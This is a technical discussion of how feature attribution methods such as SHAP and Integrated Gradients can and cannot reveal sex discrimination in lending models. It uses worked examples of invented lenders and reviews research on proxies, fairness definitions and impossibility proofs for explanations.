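The capped lender from the previous section scores applicants by min(1, income + 0.4 × sex), where sex is 1 for men. A woman with an income of 0.8 scores 0.8, and a man with the same income scores 1. If an auditor explains her result with Integrated Gradients, the attribution to sex depends on which person the auditor uses as the baseline.

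| Baseline | Output at baseline | Her score for sex | Her score for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman with no income (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| man with no income (0, 1) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| man with her income (0.8, 1) | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope for sex by the difference in sex between the person and the baseline. In the first row both are women, so the difference and the score are both 0. Every woman would get a score of 0 for sex with this baseline, however large a bonus the lender gave to men.

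In the second row, the path runs from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0). At a fraction α of the way, the total is 0.8α + 0.4(1 − α) = 0.4 + 0.4α. This never exceeds 0.8, so the cap never applies. The slope for sex is therefore 0.4 throughout, and the score is −1 × 0.4 = −0.4.

The third result follows from completeness, without computing an integral. Income is the same at both ends of the path, so its attribution is 0 and sex gets the whole difference of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The flip test and SHAP with this baseline give the same gap of 0.2.

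The choice between these baselines is a decision about fairness. European law defines direct discrimination by comparing a person with someone in a similar situation, and a man with no income isn't in a similar situation to a woman who earns 0.8. The third baseline fits that definition best. But an auditor who adopts it hardly needs an attribution method, because they can get the same answer by submitting the application twice, once as a woman and once as a man.

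When the baseline is a whole population, the scores also depend on which population is chosen. For a linear model, interventional SHAP gives each feature its weight times the difference between the person's value and the population average. Without the cap, the bonus for men has a weight of 0.4. If half the applicants are men, each man gets +0.2 for sex and each woman −0.2. If 90% are men, each man gets +0.04 and each woman −0.36. The lender's rule is the same in both cases, and so is the difference of 0.4 between a man's score and a woman's. An auditor who reported only the men's scores would find almost no effect of sex in the second case.

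Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, chose a baseline with discrimination in mind. They studied federated learning, in which many parties train a model together without pooling their data. The parties were the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, and the models predicted people's incomes from census records. The baseline for each person had the opposite sex and the average value of every other feature. For the party whose own model was most biased, the average score for sex was positive for men and negative for women, while the scores for other features barely differed between the groups. They concluded that the gap in predictions came mainly from disparate treatment.

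Another of their experiments supports that conclusion. When they shrank the 104 model parameters that act directly on sex to a tenth of their size, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.217 to 0.067 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Still, their baseline differs from a flip test because it can change income as well as sex. If the average income is 0.5, it compares the capped lender's applicant with a man who earns 0.5, and her score for sex is −0.4, twice the effect of changing her sex alone.

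### A model that never reads sex

Suppose another lender approves everyone who works long hours and rejects everyone else. Among its applicants, 80% of men and 40% of women work long hours, so their approval rates differ by 40 percentage points. Half the applicants are men, so the overall approval rate is 60%. The model does not use sex as an input, but an auditor can still add sex to the list of features and compute a SHAP score for it. The output to explain is the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

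| What is known | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| the applicant is a man | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| the applicant is a woman | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| hours, with or without sex | 1 if long, 0 if short | 1 if long, 0 if short |

In the interventional version, adding sex never changes the expected decision, so its score is 0 for everyone. In the conditional version, adding sex first lowers the expected decision for a woman from 0.6 to 0.4, a change of −0.2. Adding it after her hours changes nothing. Her score for sex is the average of the two changes, −0.1, and the same calculation gives every man +0.1.

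Interventional SHAP shows whether the model's decision would change if someone changed the sex in its input, which bears on direct discrimination. Conditional SHAP shows whether knowing an applicant's sex changes what one should expect the model to decide, which bears on whether a group is at a disadvantage. Sarpong and Commey make a similar distinction, assigning the interventional version to debugging and the conditional one to predictive importance.

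The conditional score is poor evidence about any one applicant. A woman with long hours gets −0.1 for sex even though the lender approved her and treats every man with her hours the same way. The score also does not identify a cause. It would be −0.1 if women worked shorter hours because they did more of the childcare, and also if this lender's male applicants happened to be older and further into their careers. One could say that sex affects approvals through hours in the first case, but sex and approvals are only correlated in the second.

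Researchers dispute whether a feature that the model ignores should get any credit, but such credit can help find proxies because it can expose redlining, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports an experiment that changed loan applicants' features in the order that SHAP ranked them. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one, which is a good reason to prefer it when advising applicants on what to change. The result is little evidence that the interventional ranking is better for finding proxies, because the experiment measured success by editing the model's inputs, which is what the interventional version simulates.

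Real models can behave like the working-hours lender. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, trained a model on the Adult census data and then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The score for sex correctly fell to 0, because the new model's output no longer depended on it. Yet the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The scores for marital status and relationship rose, because the new model used them as proxies for sex.

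*FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports a similar pattern for race in the same data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received favourable predictions at 56% of the other's rate. The paper attributes this to proxies but doesn't include the retraining check that Begley and colleagues used. Proxies can be hard to find because they needn't be single features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies from complex ones, in which several features reveal the protected attribute only in combination.

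An attribute can also matter for one group of applicants even when its average score is low. Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, examined 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017. Race had 3% of the total importance in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, but 91% in a separate forest trained only on large loans. The 91% therefore doesn't show how much race mattered for large loans in the first forest. It is also a share of a total that could be very small.

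### When both versions give zero

Conditional SHAP is better at detecting proxies, but it can miss them too. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that a score of 0 on the protected attribute guarantees demographic parity if the model is linear and all the features are independent of one another. Independence rules out proxies, so the guarantee does not apply when proxies are present, which is when an auditor would want it.

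Their counterexample has a feature that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and a protected attribute equal to its square. One group therefore has values of −1 and 1, and the other has −2 and 2. Suppose a lender scores people by 60 + 5 × feature. The first group's scores are 55 and 65, and the second group's are 50 and 70. Both average 60, so learning someone's group doesn't change their expected score, and both versions of SHAP give the protected attribute an attribution of 0. If the lender approves applicants who score at least 68, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

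An auditor could find this gap by explaining the decision instead of the underlying score. The overall approval rate is 25%, with 0% approved in one group and 50% in the other. Conditional SHAP then gives the protected attribute −0.125 in the first group and +0.125 in the second.

Interventional SHAP and the flip test have the opposite problem. They can distinguish between models that treat every real person identically. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that such a pair of models is possible whenever a proxy exists. The paper's case study uses German credit data in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. One lender might approve single people who want a car loan, and another might approve single men who want one. The two lenders make the same decision for everyone in the data,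 because all the single people borrowing to buy a car are men. Only the second lender fails the flip test, and it does so on women who don't appear in the data. This matters in practice if such a woman might apply in the future. If she can't exist, it's hard to see whom the second lender wrongs that the first doesn't.

Sonna and Grastien propose a definition that covers both lenders. They look for the smallest set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision. If those facts leave out sex but apply only to real people of one sex, they count as a factor of proxy discrimination. "Single and buying a car" is an example. One could object that women might have an equally easy route to approval through other facts. Sonna and Grastien respond by matching each group's sufficient facts to the aptitude they reflect and requiring equal treatment of equal aptitude. The matching has to come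 from outside the model, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which facts about a woman are equivalent to which facts about a man.

### A model that reads sex and closes the gap

A large score on sex can accompany equal outcomes. Suppose a lender scores applicants by

score = weekly hours + 10 × woman,

where woman is 1 for women and 0 for men, and approves those who reach 45. Its male applicants work 45 hours on average and its female applicants 35, with the same spread around the average. The ten points lift the women's scores to the same distribution as the men's, so the approval rates are equal. With equal numbers of each, interventional SHAP gives every woman +5 for sex and every man −5.

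If an auditor took these scores as a sign of bias and removed sex from the model, the model would start approving women at a lower rate than men. But the scores correctly show that the model uses sex. A man who works 40 hours is denied a loan that a woman with the same hours gets, which is direct unequal treatment, and American credit rules forbid using sex as a variable whichever group it helps. The auditor can't tell from the scores whether this unequal treatment of individuals is worse than the unequal outcomes it prevents.

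Begley and colleagues found this pattern in the Adult data when they trained a correction to bring an unfair model closer to demographic parity. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features.

### Scores and thresholds

If the capped lender approves everyone it rates at 0.7 or higher, the woman rated 0.8 gets her loan, as would a man with her income. Her attribution score for sex is still −0.2 or −0.4, depending on the baseline, but her sex doesn't change the decision. An applicant near the cutoff can be refused a loan because of sex even when that score is much closer to zero. The size of the score is therefore a bad guide to who was harmed, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* found that it failed to identify the decisions that protected attributes had changed.

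A bonus for men can still do harm when every applicant meets the cutoff, because the lender may later raise the cutoff or use the same score to set interest rates.

### Dividing a gap between features

Completeness lets an auditor divide a difference between groups among the features. For each applicant,

decision = average decision + sum of the applicant's SHAP scores.

Average both sides over the men, do the same for the women, and subtract. The average decision is the same constant for everyone and cancels:

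men's approval rate − women's approval rate = Σ (men's average score for feature i − women's average score for feature i).

The left side is the demographic parity gap, because the average of ones and zeros is the approval rate. For the working-hours lender, interventional SHAP gives long hours +0.4 and short hours −0.6. The men's average is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the women's is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.2, so hours account for all 40 points of the gap, while conditional SHAP assigns 20 points to hours and 20 to sex.

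The equation divides only the gap in the output the auditor explains. The worked example in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses log-odds, a rescaled version of the predicted probability, so the parts add up to a gap in average log-odds, not in approval rates. Begley and colleagues explain predicted probabilities. Their parts add up to the gap in approval rates only if the lender approves applicants at random according to those probabilities, so that someone with a predicted probability of 0.7 is approved seven times out of ten. Real lenders use cutoffs, and the lender with scores of 50, 55, 65 and 70 had no gap in average scores but a 50-percentage-point gap in approval rates.

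Because the scores must add up to the gap, Begley and colleagues argue that a lender can't hide unfairness from this kind of analysis by manipulating them. This holds for the total, but an auditor can compute the total without any attribution method. The method adds a breakdown of how much of the gap is attributed to each feature, and that breakdown can change. In their own retraining experiment, the attribution shifted from sex to marital status and relationship while the total barely changed.

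Tracing a gap between groups' predictions to a feature also doesn't show that the lender is wrong to use that feature. In one simulation in the SHAP documentation, men and women have the same true incomes, but the records understate women's. The model predicts a higher risk of default for women, and the attribution correctly traces the difference to reported income. The result would have looked the same if the women really had earned less. Understated incomes need to be corrected in the records, but if the incomes are accurate, someone has to judge whether income is a legitimate basis for lending.

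The fault may lie in the recorded outcomes rather than in the features. In another of SHAP's simulations, some of the women's defaults are missing from the records, so the training data make women look like better borrowers than they are. None of the model's four features correlates with sex, and no gap appears. When the simulation adds a score for purchases of a certain brand, which correlates with sex, the model uses it to reproduce the error in the default records, and the division attributes the resulting gap to the brand score.

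Adding sex as an input moves that entire contribution from the brand score to sex, while a contribution caused by faulty job histories stays where it was. The documentation suggests using this difference to separate errors in the outcomes from errors in the features. The separation is clean in the simulation because true defaults don't depend on sex. In real data, the contribution of sex could also reflect real differences in repayment that the other features don't explain.

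Begley and colleagues suggest weighing each feature's contribution to the gap against its contribution to accuracy. In their original model, marital status contributed most to accuracy but also heavily to the gap. This comparison is useful if the training data record repayment accurately. If the data instead record a prejudiced clerk's decisions, a proxy for the protected attribute will improve accuracy by reproducing the prejudice. In either case, a court would also want to know whether a less harmful rule would predict repayment equally well.

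Another objection is that features can cause one another. If short hours lower a woman's income, and income lowers her score, dividing the gap among features may attribute it to income although it began with hours. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes an alternative called FACTS, which divides the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome, such as sex → hours → income → approval. The auditor needs to know which features cause which to use it, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

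Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, propose to define group fairness itself through Shapley values, treating men and women, instead of features, as the players. For approval rates, a group's value is

men's value = ½ × (v(everyone) + v(men) − v(women)),

where v is the approval rate divided by that of a random classifier. The women's value swaps the last two terms, so the two values differ by v(men) − v(women), and they are equal exactly when the approval rates are. As a test for a gap this is demographic parity in different notation. The more useful part comes next, when they divide each group's value among the features and test statistically whether a feature contributes equally to both.

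Features that contribute similarly to a gap can call for different remedies. If income raises approvals for both sexes but more for men, giving it less weight narrows the gap by lowering approvals for everyone. Giving less weight to marital status, if it helps men and hurts women, raises approvals for women and lowers them for men.

Census data also show how much such a division depends on its method. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that age and working hours penalised women and that marital status penalised men. Begley and colleagues, using the same dataset, found that marital status added heavily to the gap against women. The studies used different models and different ways of removing a feature. One drops the feature, and the other fills it in with values from randomly chosen people. Both results may be calculated correctly, but a lender who wanted to know whether marital status contributed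 to the gap against women would get opposite answers.

### Defining discrimination by influence

Some researchers have tried to define discrimination in terms of influence. Grabowicz and colleagues define direct discrimination as an unlawful effect of the protected attribute on a decision while all other features stay fixed, which is the flip test in causal language. They measure its average size by taking the features of random people from the whole population and comparing the outputs for each value of the attribute. If half of the capped lender's applicants have an income of 0.6 and half have 0.8, changing women to men adds 0.4 to the output at 0.6 and 0.2 at 0.8, an average of 0.3.

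Their main contribution is a third category, induced discrimination, alongside direct and indirect discrimination. It occurs when removing the protected attribute causes a correlated feature to gain or lose influence. In their example of the prejudiced clerk, zip code gains a weight of *r* when someone deletes race and retrains the model, and that weight is the induced discrimination.

Their remedy is to train the model with race and then average race out of its predictions. The clerk's rule becomes

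rate = base − salary − average of race,

which treats everyone with the same salary alike and gives zip code nothing to do. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that this preserves the combined influence of the remaining features, by their own measure and by one based on SHAP. On data about reoffending, German credit and American incomes, most rival methods produced smaller demographic parity gaps. But those methods either relied on the protected attribute or changed the influence of features correlated with it, and they were significantly less accurate.

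The definition depends heavily on the model that still includes race. Suppose the clerk had never used race but had set higher rates in poor neighbourhoods to charge non-White borrowers more. A model trained with race would then learn the clerk's weight on zip code and a weight of 0 on race, so averaging out race would change nothing and the redlining would remain. Grabowicz and colleagues reply that a feature with an unfair connection to race should be left out, or the modeller should first predict that feature, average race out of the prediction, and use the corrected version. They acknowledge that skipping this step would result in indirect discrimination. They leave it to the law to decide, case by case, which connections are unfair.

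In path-specific fairness, a rival approach, the modeller marks each causal path from the protected attribute to the decision as fair or unfair. Grabowicz and colleagues object that nothing limits how much the attribute can influence decisions through a path marked fair, so redlining can return through that path. They also say their own method needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't require a map of how the features cause one another. Mougan and colleagues nevertheless class this method among those that assume causal knowledge, with some justification, because it assumes that no unmeasured factor distorts the relationship between the features and the decisions.

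Mougan and colleagues define equal treatment without causal assumptions. A model gives equal treatment if its SHAP scores are statistically independent of the protected attribute, so that nobody could guess a person's group from the scores better than by chance. Since the output is the sum of the scores plus a constant, equal treatment implies demographic parity. Demographic parity doesn't imply equal treatment, however. The lender that adds ten points for women approves men and women at equal rates, but the scores for hours alone would reveal a good deal about an applicant's sex.

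The audit described earlier, in which a second model guesses each person's group from the scores, provides a test of the definition. On American census data about income, with race as the protected attribute, the second model separated the groups better with the SHAP scores than with only the original model's outputs. Education was a strong source of the difference, and weekly working hours were a weaker one.

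The definition is very strict because it requires the scores to be independent of sex. In a linear model, the interventional score for working hours is the model's weight on hours times the difference between the applicant's hours and the average, so anyone who knows the weight and the average can recover the hours from the score. The scores can therefore be independent of sex only if the features that the model uses are too. A lender would have to stop using income, debt and working hours if these differed at all between men and women, however well these features predicted repayment.

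The working-hours lender fails the test although it applies the same rule to everyone, so "equal treatment" is an odd name for the standard. In law, the rule would not count as direct discrimination, and the lender could justify it against a claim of indirect discrimination. Mougan and colleagues leave it to the social sciences and the public to decide which conception of fairness policy should pursue. They also show that unequal data alone doesn't make a lender fail, because a model can still pass if it gives no weight to a feature that differs between groups.

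## What mathematical proofs say about reading model behaviour from attributions

The lenders in the previous section are invented, so they don't show whether real models have the same problems or whether a better method would avoid them. Proofs can settle some of these questions because one proof can cover every model of a certain kind. A few of these proofs support attribution scores.

### What a non-zero score proves

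Attributions work well on linear models. Suppose a lender's score is 40 + 30 × income + 4 × sex. An auditor who knows the average income can recover the 30 by dividing an applicant's interventional SHAP score for income by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. LIME returns the weights directly, as long as the user doesn't limit the number of features or penalise large coefficients. Günther, Szabados and colleagues mention a similar result for sums of one-feature functions in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). For these models, SHAP's score for income is the income function's value for the applicant minus its average over the population. They find such results reassuring, but point out that people most need explanations for far more complicated models.

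One useful result does extend to complicated models. If a model ignores sex completely, its exact score for sex is 0 under the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP. The slope for sex is 0 everywhere, so any average of slopes along a path is 0 too. Interventional SHAP gave 0 to everyone at the working-hours lender for a similar reason. An auditor who finds a non-zero score can therefore conclude that the model depends on sex somewhere. (Conditional SHAP doesn't allow this conclusion, because it gave the same applicants non-zero scores.)

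The score has to be exact, though. Software usually estimates SHAP from a sample of feature sets, and its estimate for an ignored feature can miss 0 slightly. And "somewhere" may be a place where no applicant can be. Suppose a lender uses

score = income + income × sex × (1 − sex).

Sex is always 0 or 1, so the last term is 0 for every real applicant, and the lender treats men and women identically. Yet Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives a man with an income of 1 a score of −0.17 for sex, because its path runs through values of sex between 0 and 1. Interventional SHAP gives him a score of 0 because it uses only the values 0 and 1 for sex, although it may combine them with jobs or incomes that nobody of that sex has.

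### Why a zero score proves nothing

For all three methods, a score of 0 for sex does not prove that the model ignores sex. The plain gradient gave the man above the cap a score of 0 for sex, and Integrated Gradients gave 0 to every woman when the baseline was a woman. Interventional SHAP can also give 0, because effects in opposite directions can cancel.

Suppose a lender gives every man a score of 60, every woman who works full-time 50, and every woman who works part-time 90. Half the applicants are women, and half of each sex work full-time. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 55, so it rejects full-time women and approves men with the same hours. For a full-time woman, SHAP uses these averages:

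| What is known | Average score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 65 |
| she is a woman | 70 |
| she works full-time | 55 |
| both | 50 |

Revealing her sex first raises the average by 5, and revealing it after her hours lowers it by 5. So her score for sex is 0, even though she lost ten points and the loan because she is a woman.

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that classifiers with misleading Shapley values exist for any number of features above two or three, even when all inputs and outputs are yes or no. They call a feature relevant to a decision if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision. In one of their examples, with four features, a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one gets 0.083. The 0.083 is misleading only by their standard of relevance, since the classifier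 does use that feature for other inputs.

The part-time women in the example above get +10 for sex, so an auditor who explained more people's scores would notice that something was wrong. But even a score of 0 for everyone in the data wouldn't clear the lender, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in a plane, and the output varies with both coordinates. Interventional SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where there are no data, and they chose the outputs there so that the first coordinate's score is 0 everywhere on the ring.

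They also found a remedy, which is to compute the scores for every combination of feature values, including unrealistic ones. If a feature's exact SHAP score is 0 for all of them, the model ignores that feature on all of them, and therefore on the real data too. The theorem doesn't require continuous features, so it also applies to features such as sex. There are usually too many combinations to check, but an auditor can draw a random sample of them by shuffling each column of the data independently.

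In practice, scores are rarely all exactly 0, and the guarantee for small scores is much weaker. Suppose the lender's model has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average absolute score for sex on shuffled data is at most ε. Then, sampling error aside, some model that ignores sex differs from the lender's by less than *d*²ε in mean squared error. With ten features and an average score of 0.001, that bound is 0.1, which allows a typical difference of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing that difference to about 0.03 would require an average score of 0.00001. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that there are better ways to eliminate features, and an auditor who can run the model on shuffled data can also run flip tests on it.

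### When scores are no better than guessing

Auditors usually need to know more than whether a model depends on a feature somewhere. They may also want to know how the model behaves near a particular applicant, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP, can do no better than guessing at such questions.

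The framework comes from statistical hypothesis testing. The auditor has to use only the attribution scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the applicant, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the auditor keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the auditor rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, so a specificity of 90% means that the auditor has at least a 90% chance of keeping the first hypothesis for every possible model whose output rises with income near the applicant.

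The theorem is that with a complete and linear method, an auditor's specificity and sensitivity can't add up to more than 100%, whatever rule the auditor uses to interpret the scores. An auditor who ignored the scores and guessed would always get a total of exactly 100%. For example, rejecting the first hypothesis on the toss of a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 50% each, and rejecting it at random 30% of the time gives a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%.

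It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline has some values in that range that lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any model that has one of the two behaviours inside the neighbourhood and consists of straight pieces outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, so the theorem doesn't contradict the good results for linear models.

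A model with one feature shows how the proof works. The applicant has an income of 0.5, the auditor cares about incomes from 0.4 to 0.6, and the baseline is an income of 0.2. In that neighbourhood, lender A's output equals income and lender B's equals 1 − income, so A's rises with income and B's falls. Both give the applicant 0.5. Outside the neighbourhood the outputs can take any values, so suppose both equal 0.5 at the baseline. As income goes from 0.2 to 0.4, lender A's output then slopes down from 0.5 to 0.4, and lender B's slopes up from 0.5 to 0.6.

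With a single feature, completeness forces the score for income to equal the applicant's output minus the baseline's, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both lenders. An auditor who sees only the score can't tell the lenders apart, so any rule for interpreting it that is right about A with probability 70% must be right about B with probability only 30%. The same problem arises with nonzero scores. If both lenders gave 0.2 instead of 0.5 at the baseline, both scores would be 0.3. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the score for income then depends only on the income function. The argument also holds when the baseline is a population instead of one point, because the line outside the neighbourhood can be tilted until the average output has the required value.

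Conversely, the construction shows that two lenders can treat everyone near the applicant identically and still get different attribution scores for her, because they differ in how they treat people far from her.

The plain gradient doesn't have this weakness. It depends only on the model's behaviour at the applicant, so it correctly distinguishes A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it reliably detects whether a small enough change in a feature affects the output. How small the change has to be depends on how sharply the model curves. The gradient can still fail for an income change that an applicant could really make, as it did for the man just above the cap.

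### From the worst case to trained networks

This is a worst-case result, so scores might still be reliable for models that come out of ordinary training. Perhaps no lender's model has the bends in the example. Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to this objection. One is a proof about averages for very simple models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution and the input is *x* = 1. If the baseline averages 0 and is spread widely enough, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

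The other is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset and sampled 20 examples. They then moved one numerical feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They compared these correct answers with what a user would infer from the attribution scores at 40 thresholds.

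SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on only some of the tabular datasets, and on images every method was close to guessing. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at its average, though both were often near chance.

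The experiments arguably test SHAP on a question it wasn't designed to answer. It compares an applicant with a whole population, so its scores are, unsurprisingly, a poor guide to the effect of a 10% change in her income. That is a fair defence of the method, but people do use it to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The experiments are less relevant to a score for sex, because they left out categorical features.

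### Querying the model instead

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to run the model many times. To find out whether the output changes when a feature moves by up to δ, the auditor picks *n* random values in that range, submits them all, and reports a change if any output moves. The auditor never reports a change that isn't there, so specificity is 100%. If the model's steepness is at most *L* and the smallest change that matters is ε, they give the sensitivity as

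1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ.

The fraction is the share of the range in which the change is visible. If the output can't rise by more than ε over a distance of ε/*L*, then it stays above 0 within ε/*L* of any point where it reaches ε. For a steepness of 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, the share is 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity above 90%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. With ten features the share falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of queries at roughly 20,000. That figure is optimistic because the formula assumes that the visible region lies well inside the range. If the output peaks in a corner, only half the width is available for each feature, so the share is 0.2¹⁰ and 90% sensitivity takes about 22 million queries. An auditor also has to know a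 limit on the model's steepness, which a lender may not be able to supply. Still, for one feature at a time, a handful of queries can answer the question that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't.

### Two-valued attributes

The theorem covers continuous features, because its first assumption requires a range of values around the applicant's own. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem therefore applies to income, age and many possible proxies, but not to sex recorded as 0 or 1, because the proof depends on varying the model's output between the applicant's value and the baseline's, and a binary feature has no values in between.

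In a model without interactions, a score for a two-valued attribute is in fact completely reliable, because an auditor who knows the share of women among the applicants can work back from an interventional SHAP score to the full effect of sex. The trouble starts when the effect of sex depends on other features. For the lender whose applicants are half women and half full-time, a full-time woman's score is

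score for sex = (3 × effect on full-time women + effect on part-time women) / 8,

where each effect is the number of points that being a woman adds. Suppose being a woman costs her ten points. If it also costs part-time women ten, her score is −5. If it gains them 30, her score is 0, and if it gains them 70, her score is +5. The penalty for full-time women is the same in all three cases. So a single score for sex can be as misleading as a score for income, but because of interactions, not because of bends in the model.

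Repeated querying, by contrast, becomes much easier, because each applicant has only one alternative value to try. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, calculate that if more than a fraction ε of all possible flips change the decision, about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) flip tests on random inputs are enough to find one such flip with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To have a 95% chance of detecting a bias that affects 1% of flips, an auditor needs 299 tests, or about 3,000 if the bias affects 0.1%. This works for any model, however complicated. If the auditor finds no difference, the model may still have a rarer bias than the test was designed to find.

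Explanations can sometimes reduce the number of queries. For a linear classifier, Yadav and colleagues need only one query if the lender also returns the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. The difference between that input and the applicant's is proportional to the model's weights, so if sex stays the same, its weight is 0. For a decision tree, they use the path of yes-or-no questions that led to each decision, and in the worst case they need about as many queries as the tree has nodes. Their results assume that the lender answers truthfully and don't cover SHAP or the other attribution methods.

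### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question than whether scores can distinguish between two hypotheses. They want to know whether an explanation narrows down what the model might be doing at all. Their procedure has three steps:

1. List every model that the auditor considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels.
2. Keep those that give the applicant the output she received.
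3. Of these, keep those that would also give her the same explanation.

They call an explanation non-trivial if the last step removes even one model. This condition is easy to meet. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is 0 almost everywhere, so learning that it is 0 at one applicant rules out only the trees whose output jumps exactly there. They call an explanation informative if the last step also reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set of models.

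Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit noise. To calculate it, we draw *n* applicants at random, label each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the model in the class with the highest average of label × output. The complexity is the mean of this highest average over many draws. A class with a single model has complexity 0, because a fixed model fits random labels no better than chance. If the class contains one model that outputs +1 for everyone and another that always outputs −1, and *n* is 2, the two labels agree half the time and one of the models fits them perfectly, for a score of 1. The other half of the time the labels differ and both models score 0, so the complexity is ½. Trees of unlimited depth with outputs between −1 and 1 can fit any labels, so their complexity is 1.

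If the models that remain can fit noise as well as before, the explanation has revealed very little about how the lender treats anyone else. For a linear model, the applicant's output and gradient together determine the whole formula. Only one model is left and the complexity drops to 0. For richer classes, the results are mostly negative:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
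| Gradient | all differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree; linear functions with tiny wiggles | linear functions; functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth; functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid |

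A model can be almost linear, with wiggles too small to see on a graph, but those wiggles can be steep enough to give the gradient any value.

SHAP's failure is less obvious, because SHAP takes into account the model's behaviour over the whole population. The proof uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with her. When features are continuous, a random applicant almost never has exactly the same income or age as she does. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of the *n* random applicants in their own tiny compartment and give them the labels the coin produced, without changing the first applicant's scores.

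This argument also assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover sex, which a woman shares with half of all applicants. It may well still hold with a two-valued feature added, because the compartments can be small enough to barely affect the averages for men and women, but Günther and colleagues don't prove that.

A lender can make explanations informative in two ways. It can guarantee a property of the model, such as that its trees have at most ten levels or that its slopes change slowly, or it can add a guarantee to the explanation itself. For example, if the lender certifies that the gradient changes by no more than a stated rate within a stated distance of the applicant, the gradient becomes informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes.

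An explanation is informative without further guarantees if it holds across a whole region with no exceptions, such as "the model approves everyone with an income above 0.7". If that rule holds for only 95% of such people, it isn't informative for trees of unlimited depth, because the auditor doesn't know where the exceptions are.

"Informative" is a yes-or-no label, so the positive results don't show how much an auditor would learn. SHAP counts as informative for trees of any fixed depth, even a thousand levels, but at that depth the reduction in complexity could be far too small to matter. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

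### The auditor's narrower question

An auditor investigating discrimination may only need to know whether the model uses a protected attribute, which doesn't require reconstructing the model. An explanation can show whether it does, even if the explanation is uninformative by this definition. Suppose the lender's model is a tree of unlimited depth, and an applicant's exact SHAP score for age, which is both protected and continuous, is −0.1. The theorem applies, so her explanation is uninformative. Yet the score rules out every tree that ignores age, so the auditor knows that the model uses it. The complexity still doesn't fall, because the trees that use age can fit noise without the others.

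Günther and colleagues consider a related objection, that a local explanation should account for only one decision. They reply that nobody can judge a method from single explanations alone, because every practical method also probes the model on other inputs to get its results. That is a good answer to someone who wants reasons for one decision, but it doesn't address the auditor's point, which concerns a yes-or-no fact about the whole model. Their conclusion that nobody can deduce tangible information from such explanations without added guarantees is too strong for the auditor's question.

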